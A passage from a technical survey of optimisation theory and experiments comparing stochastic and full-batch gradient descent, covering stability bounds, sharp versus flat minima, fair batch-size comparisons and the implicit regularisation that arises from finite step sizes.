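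SGD and GD thus reach the same bound for the same number of steps, SGD through rare large disturbances and GD through constant small ones. The theorem explains why a short training run generalises, but the explanation would work equally well without random sampling. If both methods make ten passes over the data at the same learning rate, GD has a far smaller bound than SGD, because it takes only ten steps and its weights hardly move.

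SGD's advantage here is that it needs less computation. Hardt and colleagues estimate that reaching a test loss within about 1/√N of the best takes on the order of N single-example gradients with SGD and N^1.5 with GD. For 50,000 examples, that is 50,000 gradients with SGD and about 11 million with GD, ignoring constants.

### Deep networks and the order of the examples

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so two runs can drift apart even on examples they share. Smoothness guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + ηβ. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the limit is 1.01 per step, which compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

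Random order helps with this part of the proof because the replaced example is equally likely to come up at any point in a shuffled pass, so SGD usually takes many steps before the two runs differ. If the step sizes shrink quickly, the difference then has little time to grow. GD uses the replaced example from the first step, so if training starts on a ridge between two valleys, that one example could decide which valley it enters. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for GD in the non-convex case.

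However, their non-convex bound requires the step size at step t to be at most c/t, for a constant c. For ten passes over 50,000 examples, with L = β = c = 1, it limits the gap to 0.04. The step sizes then add up to only about 14, compared with 50,000 at a constant rate of 0.1. Raising c to 9 increases the bound to about 4, which is useless again. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the extension to non-convex losses as having "a much weaker quantitative bound".

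Hardt and colleagues also tested stability directly by training pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one example, then measuring how far apart their weights moved. On image and text tasks, the distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, although the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalisation gap. On ImageNet, the weights diverged much further if the differing example came at the start of each epoch than if it came at the end. These experiments support the role of step size and timing, but they don't isolate the effect of random sampling because none included a full-batch run.

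Uniform stability has a more basic problem as an explanation for deep networks, because it has to hold for every dataset, including one with random labels. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a generalisation gap of 0.90 in error, so any valid stability limit for that training procedure must be at least that large. Such a limit cannot explain why the gap was only 0.14 with the true labels.

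Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, might speed up training but reduce stability, though they left the question open. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion.

### Convex problems where full-batch training does worse

The argument for two coupled runs also fails if the loss is convex but has corners. The loss |w|, for example, has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. If two runs are at 0.01 and −0.01, a step of size 0.1 takes them to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18 even though both used the same loss. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) that corners can add a term of order η√T to the distance after T steps. For one pass at the standard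 step size of 1/√N, this term is about 1, so the stability bound is useless for both SGD and GD.

One pass of SGD still has a good guarantee, which dates from work by Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983. Each step uses a new example, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true expected loss. SGD is in effect minimising the test loss directly, and the proof does not use the training loss. If the best weights are at a distance D from the start, the expected test loss ends up within DL/√N of the best possible value, which is about 0.0045 for D = L = 1 and N = 50,000 examples.

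GD has no such guarantee, and Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that it can do much worse. For any step size and number of steps, they construct a convex problem on which GD's expected test loss exceeds the best possible value by at least a constant times

η√T + 1/(ηT)

up to a maximum of order 1. The first term comes from overfitting and the second from too little training. Keeping both below ε requires η to be at most ε/√T and at least 1/(εT), which is possible only if T is at least 1/ε⁴. SGD needs about 1/ε² steps. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps for SGD and 100 million for GD, up to constants.

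The construction relies on weights that the training data happen not to constrain. Each example has a separate coin toss for every weight, and heads adds the square of that weight to the example's loss. The best solution is to leave all the weights at zero. With ten training examples, a given weight has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never getting heads, so a million weights will include nearly a thousand such "bad" ones. Moving a bad weight away from zero doesn't change the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples.

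Gradient descent starting from zero would not move the bad weights, which no training example penalises, on its own, so the construction adds two more terms to the loss. The first is a very slight slope. Each example pushes the weights it does not penalise slightly up and the weights it does penalise much more strongly down, so only the bad weights rise on average over the training set. The second term penalises the largest positive weight and has a corner wherever two weights tie for largest. At every step it lowers the largest weight by the step size η, and another bad weight then becomes the largest. After T steps, about T bad weights are each at −η, and the expected test loss is about ½η²T. A modified version of the problem raises this to order η√T.

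SGD avoids the bad weights on its first pass because they can't be identified from a single example. About half of all weights are unpenalised in any one example, and finding the few that are unpenalised in every example takes the whole dataset. GD's gradient contains that information from the first step because it averages over all the examples.

*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to every method that uses only the exact full-batch gradient, including methods with momentum, adaptive step sizes or explicit penalties that do not depend on the data, and GD with artificial noise added. With N training examples, SGD needs on the order of N steps to come within about 1/√N of the best test loss, while any full-batch method can need on the order of N². Each full-batch step processes all N examples, so the number of single-example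 gradients can rise from the order of N to N³.

If SGD did better here because its path was noisy, adding noise to GD should help too, but in these problems noise that doesn't depend on the data does not help. Full-batch methods lack access to individual examples. The theorem therefore does not cover full-batch training with a penalty on how much gradients vary between examples, because computing that penalty requires each example's gradient.

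These are worst-case results about problems designed to make GD fail. They rule out a general theorem that GD and SGD generalise equally well on convex losses, but they don't imply a difference on photographs or text. GD succeeds on the same problems if it takes enough very small steps. The original construction needs more than 2^N weights, which is impractical for any real dataset, though later versions need only a number proportional to N.

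### Random order or fresh data

In these comparisons, SGD differs from GD by sampling examples at random and by using each one only once. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) separated these two differences by letting SGD continue for a second pass. At the step size optimal for one pass, the excess test loss can jump from order 1/√N to a constant by the end of the second pass. From then on, SGD's worst case follows the same formula as GD's, η√T + 1/(ηT).

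Reshuffling between passes does not prevent this overfitting, and drawing examples independently at random leads to the same result after about N log N steps. Once SGD has been through the dataset, its weights can carry enough information about the examples to cause overfitting. The protection on the first pass therefore came from fresh data, which random order alone could not replace. Most image networks train for dozens of passes, so the one-pass guarantee does not cover them.

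Vansover-Hager and colleagues also show that the generalisation gap can be a poor guide to how well the first pass has worked. In some problems, one-pass SGD reaches the best guaranteed test loss while its loss on the examples it has just used remains much higher, so the gap is large and negative. A stability bound limits the size of the gap in either direction, so it must also be large in these cases, however good the model is.

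### A problem where full-batch training needs fewer examples

Reusing data is sometimes an advantage. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved this for single-index models, a simple non-convex problem that theorists use to study how networks learn features. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The label depends only on the input's component along one hidden direction, and the task is to find that direction. In the basic version, the label is the square of the component, so the component's sign is lost. This is a form of phase retrieval, a problem that arises in optics when a detector records the strength of a signal but not its phase.

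A random starting guess has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the hidden direction, or 0.001 for a million dimensions. One-pass SGD needs on the order of d log d examples to raise this correlation to a level that does not vanish as d grows. The correlation grows by a roughly constant factor every d steps, so it takes about log d rounds of d steps to become substantial, and each round requires new examples because one-pass SGD uses each example only once.

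With squared labels in d dimensions, full-batch GD does no better than one-pass SGD. A few examples have extremely large labels, and with fewer than about d log d examples, these can dominate the average gradient and move the weights towards fitting them. Kovačević and colleagues solved this by capping the square at a fixed maximum, both in the labels and in the model. GD then needs only a constant multiple of d examples, while the d log d lower bound for one-pass SGD still applies. When d is one million, log d is about 14, but the actual ratio between the two sample sizes also depends on unknown constants.

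In a second version of the problem, with squared error and very small initial weights, they proved that GD finds the hidden direction exactly, again with a number of examples proportional to d. It takes about log d steps to get close, after which the error shrinks geometrically. Each step processes all the examples, so getting close takes on the order of d log d single-example gradients, about as many as one-pass SGD uses in the first version. GD needs fewer examples because it reuses them.

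In the proof, SGD samples at random and uses each example once, while GD uses all the examples at every step and so reuses them many times. The proof therefore does not show that random sampling is harmful, although the paper's title could suggest it. Kovačević and colleagues attribute GD's gain to data reuse. Testing the effect of sampling itself would require comparing GD with SGD that makes several passes over the same examples. The lower bound for SGD also covers only step sizes up to about 1/d, so it does not rule out every one-pass schedule.

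Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, had already made a comparison of that kind on phase retrieval without the cap. They used 1,000 dimensions and 3,000 examples, and both GD and SGD could reuse the data as often as they liked. Each SGD step used a random half of the examples. They also tried persistent SGD, in which an example that enters or leaves the batch tends to stay in or out for many steps. All the methods started from a guess with a correlation of 0.2, and each ran on 500 newly drawn problems:

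| Training | Runs that reached a training loss near zero |
|---|---|
| Full-batch GD | 9% |
| SGD | 30% |
| Persistent SGD | 99% |

Random sampling clearly helped here, and data reuse cannot explain the benefit because all three methods reused the data. GD got stuck in poor local minima, sometimes very close to the solution, while the changing batches let SGD escape. But too much noise did harm, and the best batches contained a large share of the data.

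Noise in training helped in this experiment by improving the fit to the training data, whereas regularisation usually worsens that fit in exchange for a smaller generalisation gap. The labels contain no noise, and a training loss of zero means that the network has found the hidden signal, so the test loss is also zero. Large networks can usually fit their training data without this help. Mignacco and colleagues point out that such networks have whole regions of weights with zero training error and good generalisation, while phase retrieval has a single solution, up to its sign, surrounded by points where training can get stuck.

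## Small and large batches, and what makes a comparison fair, 2016 to 2020

The stability results do not settle whether batch noise helps the networks that people actually train. By 2016 this had become a practical question, because splitting a large batch across many processors can shorten training, but practitioners had long reported that the resulting models were worse. Over the next four years researchers disagreed about whether large batches harm generalisation, and much of the disagreement came from how they set up their comparisons.

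### Sharp minima as an explanation

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Each figure is an average of five runs:

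| Network and data | Training accuracy, small batch | Training accuracy, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66% | 99.92% | 98.03% | 97.81% |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99% | 98.35% | 64.02% | 59.45% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 99.66% | 80.04% | 77.26% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89.24% | 87.26% |
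| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.56% | 99.88% | 49.58% | 46.45% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10% | 99.57% | 63.08% | 57.81% |

Networks trained with small and large batches both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 points lower with large batches. Keskar and colleagues call this shortfall the "generalization gap". The term usually means the difference between training and test accuracy, which also widened for the deep CIFAR-10 network, from 10.75 points with small batches to 12.73 with large ones.

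Their explanation was that large-batch training ends in sharp minima and small-batch training in flat ones, an idea that goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. To measure sharpness, they let every weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the combined change that raised the training loss most. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, the loss rose by roughly 0.09 around the small-batch solution and by roughly 9 around the large-batch one. The usual intuition is that the test loss has a slightly different shape from the training loss, so weights at the bottom of a narrow training valley may sit partway up the side of the test valley. In a wide valley, the same mismatch would raise the test loss less. On this account, gradient noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, and later theories work out this mechanism in detail.

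A second experiment suggested that the noise matters mainly early in training. Keskar and colleagues trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch, and continued training every copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy. Later copies ended in flatter minima and had better test accuracy.

One of their own results fits the explanation badly, because a sharp minimum evidently generalised as well as a flat one. When they randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch solution was still more than 50 times as sharp as the small-batch solution trained on unaltered images.

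### Changing the sharpness without changing the function

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the more basic objection that, in many networks, rescaling the weights changes the sharpness without changing any prediction.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit outputs w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output for any x. If the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, then any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example exactly. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at these solutions is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (0.1, 10). The second solution is about 50 times as sharp by this measure, but it makes the same predictions as the first on all data, including unseen data.

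The same trick works between the layers of any network that uses the rectifier, an activation function that was already standard in 2017. For every minimum that generalises well, there is therefore an equivalent one that is as sharp as one likes. The trick can also inflate the sharpness measure that allows each weight to move by a small fixed amount. If the first layer's weights are tiny, a permitted movement can set them all to zero, which destroys the function the network has learned and greatly raises the loss. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for a second measure used by Keskar and colleagues, which searches only 100 random directions.

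This rules out sharpness, measured in these ways, as the property that makes a network generalise. But the rescaling argument isn't enough to dismiss the original measurements, because it doesn't explain why large batches would produce badly scaled layers.

A natural fix is to make each disturbance proportional to the weight it disturbs. In the example, raising both weights by 10% changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.21, whether the weights started at (1, 1) or (0.1, 10). Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested such measures, called adaptive sharpness, on several hundred models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

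- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, which differed only in the random seed of their final training on a reasoning task, it never exceeded 0.04.
- For 200 residual networks that had fitted CIFAR-10 to within 1% training error, sharpness did predict test error, but only among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Across all of them the correlation was 0.30 on one version of the measure and −0.36 on another.

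Sharpness did track the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter solutions. Flatness and test accuracy therefore rise together when a higher rate helps generalisation, and move in opposite directions when it does harm. For example, among some models that started from CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images, flatter versions did worse on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches, because high learning rates had overwritten useful features from pre-training.

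Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model in which the right sharpness measure depends on the data. In this model, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a good guide when only a few inputs matter. Worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest coefficient, which suits problems where all the inputs matter about equally.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied networks with two layers of weights and proved that flatness implies good generalisation in some cases. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, though algorithms that seek flat solutions sometimes still find good ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes artificial tasks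 on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. The association that Keskar and colleagues measured held for their networks but is not a general rule, so a claim that batch noise reduces overfitting must be based on test performance.

### Fewer updates, and less noise in each

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the poorer generalisation of large-batch training to its smaller number of updates. Most of their experiments compared batches of 128 and 4,096, so the large batch made 1/32 as many updates over the same number of epochs. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grew only as the logarithm of the number of updates. If good solutions lie far from the start, a run with few updates may not reach them.

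They made three changes to large-batch training, each on top of the last. The first was a higher learning rate. Since the typical noise in an update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size, they multiplied the rate by √32, or about 5.7, which restores the noise to its small-batch level. The second was ghost batch normalisation, in which the program splits the large batch into groups of 128 and normalises each group separately. Finally, they trained for 32 times as many epochs, to equalise the number of updates. Validation accuracy improved as follows:

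| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | With higher learning rate | With ghost normalisation too | With equal updates too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

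(The Wide ResNet used a small batch of 256, so its factor was 16 instead of 32.)

For ResNet44, the large batch lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The higher learning rate then raised it by 3.2 points, ghost normalisation by 1.2, and the extra updates by 2.6, which left the large batch slightly ahead of the small one. These gains vary a good deal between networks. Ghost normalisation added almost nothing for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, but it helped the Wide ResNet more than the learning rate did. The gains also depend on the order in which Hoffer and colleagues made the changes, because they did not test each one alone.

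They concluded that large batches have no inherent problem with generalisation. That is fair about batch size, but it doesn't show that noise is unnecessary, because the first two changes put noise back. They also tried keeping the learning rate the same and multiplying each example's gradient by a random factor, which worked about as well. Dropout and random labels, whose noise has a different pattern across the weights, did not reduce the shortfall.

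Another finding by Hoffer and colleagues casts doubt on the stopping rule in the earlier experiments. They kept training at a high learning rate after the validation error had levelled off. The error showed no visible improvement until they lowered the rate, and then it fell further than if they had lowered the rate earlier. A loss that has stopped improving at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that training has finished.

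### Three ways to equalise a comparison

Any comparison of batch sizes has to hold something equal. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, distinguish three budgets. If a run with a batch size of 128 makes 200 passes over 50,000 images, at 391 updates each, the budgets work out like this:

| Budget | Batch size 128 | Batch size 50,000 |
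|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 200 epochs, 78,200 updates | 200 epochs, 200 updates |
| Equal updates | 200 epochs, 78,200 updates | 78,200 epochs, 78,200 updates |
| Unlimited | As many updates as it needs | As many updates as it needs |

Training both runs for the same number of epochs gives them the same amount of computation, about 10 million single-image gradients each. That is the right budget for someone who wants the best model for a given spending on computation. But it is nearly useless here for testing whether noise regularises, because the large-batch run makes only 200 updates, which are rarely enough to fit the training data.

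If both runs get the same number of updates, the full-batch run uses 391 times the computation. The comparison now favours full-batch training, because each of its steps uses an exact gradient and the run processes far more images. With a budget of only 200 updates, the small-batch run would process 25,600 images, about half the dataset, and would do worse for that reason alone.

An unlimited budget lets each run continue until its test performance stops improving. For example, the small-batch run might stop after 300 epochs (117,300 updates) and the full-batch run after 20,000 epochs (20,000 updates). This comes closest to showing which method finds the better solution, but it is hard to carry out. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) needed millions of updates at small batch sizes and thousands of epochs at large ones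 to approach the limit on MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets. After up to 25 hours of training for each setting, they were still not certain they had reached it.

### Why each batch size needs its own learning rate

Two common rules scale the learning rate with the batch size. The square-root rule, which Hoffer and colleagues used, keeps the noise in each update the same. The linear rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, keeps the noise over a whole epoch the same. For example, if the batch size B and the learning rate η both double, one new update replaces two old ones. If the gradient of one example has noise of standard deviation s, each old update has noise ηs/√B, and two together have √2 times that. The new update has noise 2ηs/√(2B), which is the same amount. The average movement also matches, because the new step is twice as large.

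Both rules fail for large enough batches because the curvature of the loss limits the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is λ, full-batch gradient descent diverges if the rate is above 2/λ. Suppose λ is 4, so the limit is 0.5, and the best rate for a batch size of 128 is 0.1. For a batch size of 50,000, the square-root rule gives about 2 and the linear rule about 39, so both would make training diverge. Leaving the rate at 0.1 would be safe but five times slower than necessary. A researcher who used any of these rates could conclude that full-batch training does not work, when the learning rate was the problem. In a real network, the curvature also changes during training, so researchers have to find the limit by trial.

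Shallue and colleagues did this with 168,160 models trained on seven image and text datasets. They searched separately for the best learning rate, momentum and, where relevant, decay schedule at every batch size, usually with 100 trials each. The best learning rate tended to rise with the batch size, but in some cases it fell, and neither rule described it reliably.

They then counted the updates each batch size needed to reach a fixed error on held-out data. At first, doubling the batch halved the number of updates. Beyond some batch size the savings shrank, and eventually a larger batch saved nothing. The savings began to shrink at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, depending on the model, the data and the optimiser. Past that point, a comparison at equal epochs favours small batches, because large ones need more epochs to reach the same error.

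Masters and Luschi reported in 2018 that the test performance of a small residual network on CIFAR-10 fell once the batch size exceeded 16, when training used the same number of epochs at each batch size. Shallue and colleagues reproduced this threshold with plain SGD but found that it rose to 256 with momentum, so the apparent limit was largely due to the choice of optimiser.

"Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training" reported "no evidence that larger batch sizes degrade out-of-sample performance". Small batches did better when runs were compared after the same number of epochs, while large batches did better after the same number of updates. With budgets large enough that further training would have helped little, the differences were so small that they could have been due to chance. The direct evidence for this comes from small convolutional networks trained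 on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. For a transformer trained on news text, no practical budget was large enough to reach that point, and the best result came from the longest training.

Shallue and colleagues' ImageNet experiments are less favourable to large batches than their main conclusion. With batches of more than 16,384 images, a standard residual network could not reach the target error of 25% within the training budget until they added label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes but had no visible effect at small ones. Stronger weight decay and artificial Gaussian noise on the gradients had not controlled the overfitting. They accept that small batches may regularise, but argue that other techniques can replace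 that effect.

### Lower training loss, worse test accuracy

Smith and colleagues designed an experiment that removed the usual excuses for large batches. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for exactly 9,765 updates at each batch size and chose the learning rate separately each time. Ghost normalisation over groups of 64 images kept the noise in the batch statistics constant, so only the gradient noise varied. For every learning rate they made 15 runs and averaged the best 12:

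| Batch size | Passes over the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Up to a batch size of 2,048, larger batches did better on both training and test data, as expected when training processes more images. Above that size, test accuracy fell even though training loss stayed lower than at 2,048. At 16,384, training loss was a third of its value at 2,048, but test accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Poor optimisation cannot explain the drop in test accuracy, because the large batches fitted the training data better.

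The large-batch runs also made many more passes over the data, which could have caused overfitting by itself. Smith and colleagues checked this at a batch size of 16,384 and found that stopping after fewer updates did not give higher test accuracy. They chose the learning rates by test accuracy, so the figures are slightly optimistic, but they chose them the same way for every batch size.

Other models gave similar results, though the size of the effect varied. For an LSTM trained on Penn Treebank for a fixed number of updates, raising the batch size from 64 to 256 increased test perplexity from 81.7 to 92.2 but reduced training perplexity from 23.3 to 15.7. For a network trained to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits, raising the batch size from 64 to 4,096 increased test error only from 2.91 to 2.98.

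They explain the results by the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which they call the temperature. As in the linear rule, this ratio sets the strength of the noise over an epoch. After allowing for momentum, the best rate for batches of 2,048 was 8. Keeping the same temperature with batches of 32,768 would require a rate of 128, but the best rate was 32. They argue that the curvature limit keeps the rate for very large batches too low to make up for the missing noise.

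A further experiment, which kept the batch size at 64 and raised the training budget from 50 to 6,400 epochs, supports the idea that some noise is useful however long training lasts. Over that range, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. When the initial and final rates were tuned separately, test accuracy was best with a high rate at first and a very low one at the end. This agrees with the earlier finding that small batches matter most at the beginning of training.

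### Checking that the control has fitted its data

A control that has not fitted its training data says little about generalisation. Suppose that SGD and full-batch training each run for 200 epochs on the 50,000 images, with these invented results:

| Training | Updates | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78,200 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Full batch, stopped early | 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
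| Full batch, trained to the same loss | 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

After 200 updates, full-batch training has a far worse test loss than SGD, but only because its training loss is still high, so this comparison shows that SGD optimises faster. The last row controls for training loss. With training loss equal, the test loss is 0.10 higher without sampling noise, and a larger generalisation gap accounts for all of that difference.

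In the speech experiment of Keskar and colleagues, large-batch training reached a training accuracy of only 98.35%, which varied by about two points between runs, so part of its 4.6-point shortfall on the test set may reflect incomplete training. The CIFAR-10 results of Smith and colleagues come close to comparing batch sizes at equal training loss. At a batch size of 32,768, the training loss was 0.039, between the losses at 2,048 and 4,096, but the test accuracy was about five points lower than at either of those sizes.

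Matching runs on training loss can also mislead. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss just by making its outputs larger. If it gives the right one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. Doubling the outputs raises the probability to about 0.988 and cuts the loss to 0.012, without changing the predicted class. Two runs with equal training losses may therefore differ in how many examples they get right, so it helps to match training accuracy as well. Stopping one run early to match another can also reduce overfitting in that run. It is safer to let both runs finish their learning-rate schedules and report the training loss, the test loss and the gap for each.

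### Whether something else can replace the noise

The experiments of Shallue and colleagues and those of Smith and colleagues are compatible, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Smith and colleagues kept weight decay and data augmentation the same at every batch size, and very large batches did worse. Shallue and colleagues also found this on ImageNet until they added label smoothing. In both cases small batches provided some regularisation, and at least on ImageNet, label smoothing could provide it instead.

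It still holds that each batch size needs its own learning rate and that comparisons at equal epochs favour small batches. The experiments at equal updates contradicted the broader claim that large batches never reduce test accuracy. However, Smith and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the architectures they tried and to one family of learning-rate schedules, and they did not retune the explicit regularisation for large batches. Their largest batch held 32,768 of the 50,000 images, so some sampling noise remained. From 2021, researchers showed that full-batch training, which has no sampling noise, could match SGD on CIFAR-10 when they adjusted the rest of the training.

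## The hidden penalty in SGD with finite steps, 2018 to 2026

SGD drifts steadily towards weights at which different batches have similar gradients. This drift is in addition to the random shaking that, in many explanations of batch noise, knocks the weights out of narrow valleys. It arises because training takes steps of finite size, and theorists can express it as a penalty added to the training loss. The penalty gives a reason to expect batch sampling to narrow the generalisation gap, but the theory assumes small steps, and some of the supporting experiments don't separate the penalty from other effects of training in batches.

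### Finite steps and the modified loss

With a tiny learning rate, GD traces a smooth curve known as gradient flow, which heads straight downhill at every point. With a larger one, GD leaves this curve because each step uses only the slope at its starting point, even though the slope changes along the way. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, is a way to find a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes almost exactly through the points that GD visits. Barrett and Dherin applied it to neural networks in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020).

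For a single weight w with loss ½w², the slope is w, so a GD step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow for the same time, 0.1, multiplies it by e^−0.1, or about 0.9048. On the steeper loss 0.525w², gradient flow multiplies it by e^−0.105, or about 0.9003. Changing the loss therefore reduces the difference between gradient flow and the GD step from 0.0048 to 0.0003.

To find the modified loss in general, let the flow move at a speed of −L′ + ηc, where c is an unknown correction. To second order, a time of η takes the weight to

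w − ηL′ + η²c + ½η²L″L′

A GD step ends at w − ηL′, so c must be −½L″L′, which is −¼ times the derivative of (L′)². With many weights, GD therefore nearly follows gradient flow on the loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient. For the loss ½w² and η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.025w², as in the example. The error per step falls from order η² to order η³, and *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) explains how further correction terms reduce it more.

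The extra term penalises steep parts of the loss, which changes the path GD takes. This matters when many sets of weights fit the data exactly, because the path determines which of them GD reaches. Barrett and Dherin showed this with a model whose output depends only on the product of two weights, as in the earlier rescaling example. Higher learning rates led GD to flatter exact fits, in which the two weights have a smaller sum of squares. The term is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't change which weights fit the data best, and it doesn't help GD escape from a poor local minimum.

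In their experiments on handwritten digits, networks trained with higher learning rates had smaller gradients and better test accuracy, though all of them classified every training example correctly. Explicitly adding the penalty to the loss raised the test accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%. This theory doesn't involve sampling, since full-batch GD already has a hidden penalty. Using batches adds a further effect.

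### A penalty on disagreement between batches

Suppose an epoch consists of two batches with losses L₁ and L₂, whose average is L. If SGD uses the first batch first, it measures the second gradient at a point that has already moved by −ηL₁′. That gradient is therefore about L₂′ − ηL₂″L₁′, and the epoch ends at

w − η(L₁′ + L₂′) + η²L₂″L₁′

If the batches come in the opposite order, the last term is η²L₁″L₂′. The average over the two orders is η²/2 times the derivative of the product L₁′L₂′. SGD therefore drifts, on average, towards weights where this product is larger, meaning the two batches pull more strongly in the same direction.

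Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carried out this calculation for any number of batches and compared the result with gradient flow over a whole epoch. Averaged over all the orders in which the batches could come, SGD nearly follows gradient flow on

L + (η/4) × (average of ‖∇Lₖ‖² over the batches)

The average of a squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, so the modified loss is also

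L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) × (average of ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖² over the batches)

The middle term is the penalty that GD already has. The last term appears only when training uses batches, and it penalises differences between their gradients. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives a shorter argument for the same idea. Each SGD step is a GD step on the loss of one batch, so it carries GD's penalty on the gradient of that batch.

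In an invented example that shows the drift, the first batch has the loss 3 + ½w² and the second 3 − ½w², for w between −2.3 and 2.3. The training loss, their average, is 3 everywhere, so the full gradient is zero and GD never moves. The batch gradients are w and −w. Starting from w = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, SGD steps down to 1.8 on the first batch, then up to 1.98 on the second. In the reverse order, it steps up to 2.2, then down to 1.98. The weight shrinks by 1% per epoch in either order and reaches 0.1 after about 300 epochs.

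At w = 2 the batch gradients are 2 and −2, so the penalty is (0.1/4) × 4 = 0.1. At w = 0.1 they are 0.1 and −0.1, so the penalty is (0.1/4) × 0.01 = 0.00025. Both solutions have the same training loss and a full gradient of zero, so GD is not biased towards either. SGD is biased towards the second about as strongly as if its training loss were lower by 0.1.

Smith and colleagues also averaged over the ways of dividing the data into batches. When the batch is a small part of the dataset, the penalty on disagreement is η/(4B) times the variance of the single-example gradients, where B is the batch size. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this penalty unchanged, which agrees with the linear scaling rule. The penalty disappears when one batch contains the whole training set.

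### Large steps, independent draws and exact fits

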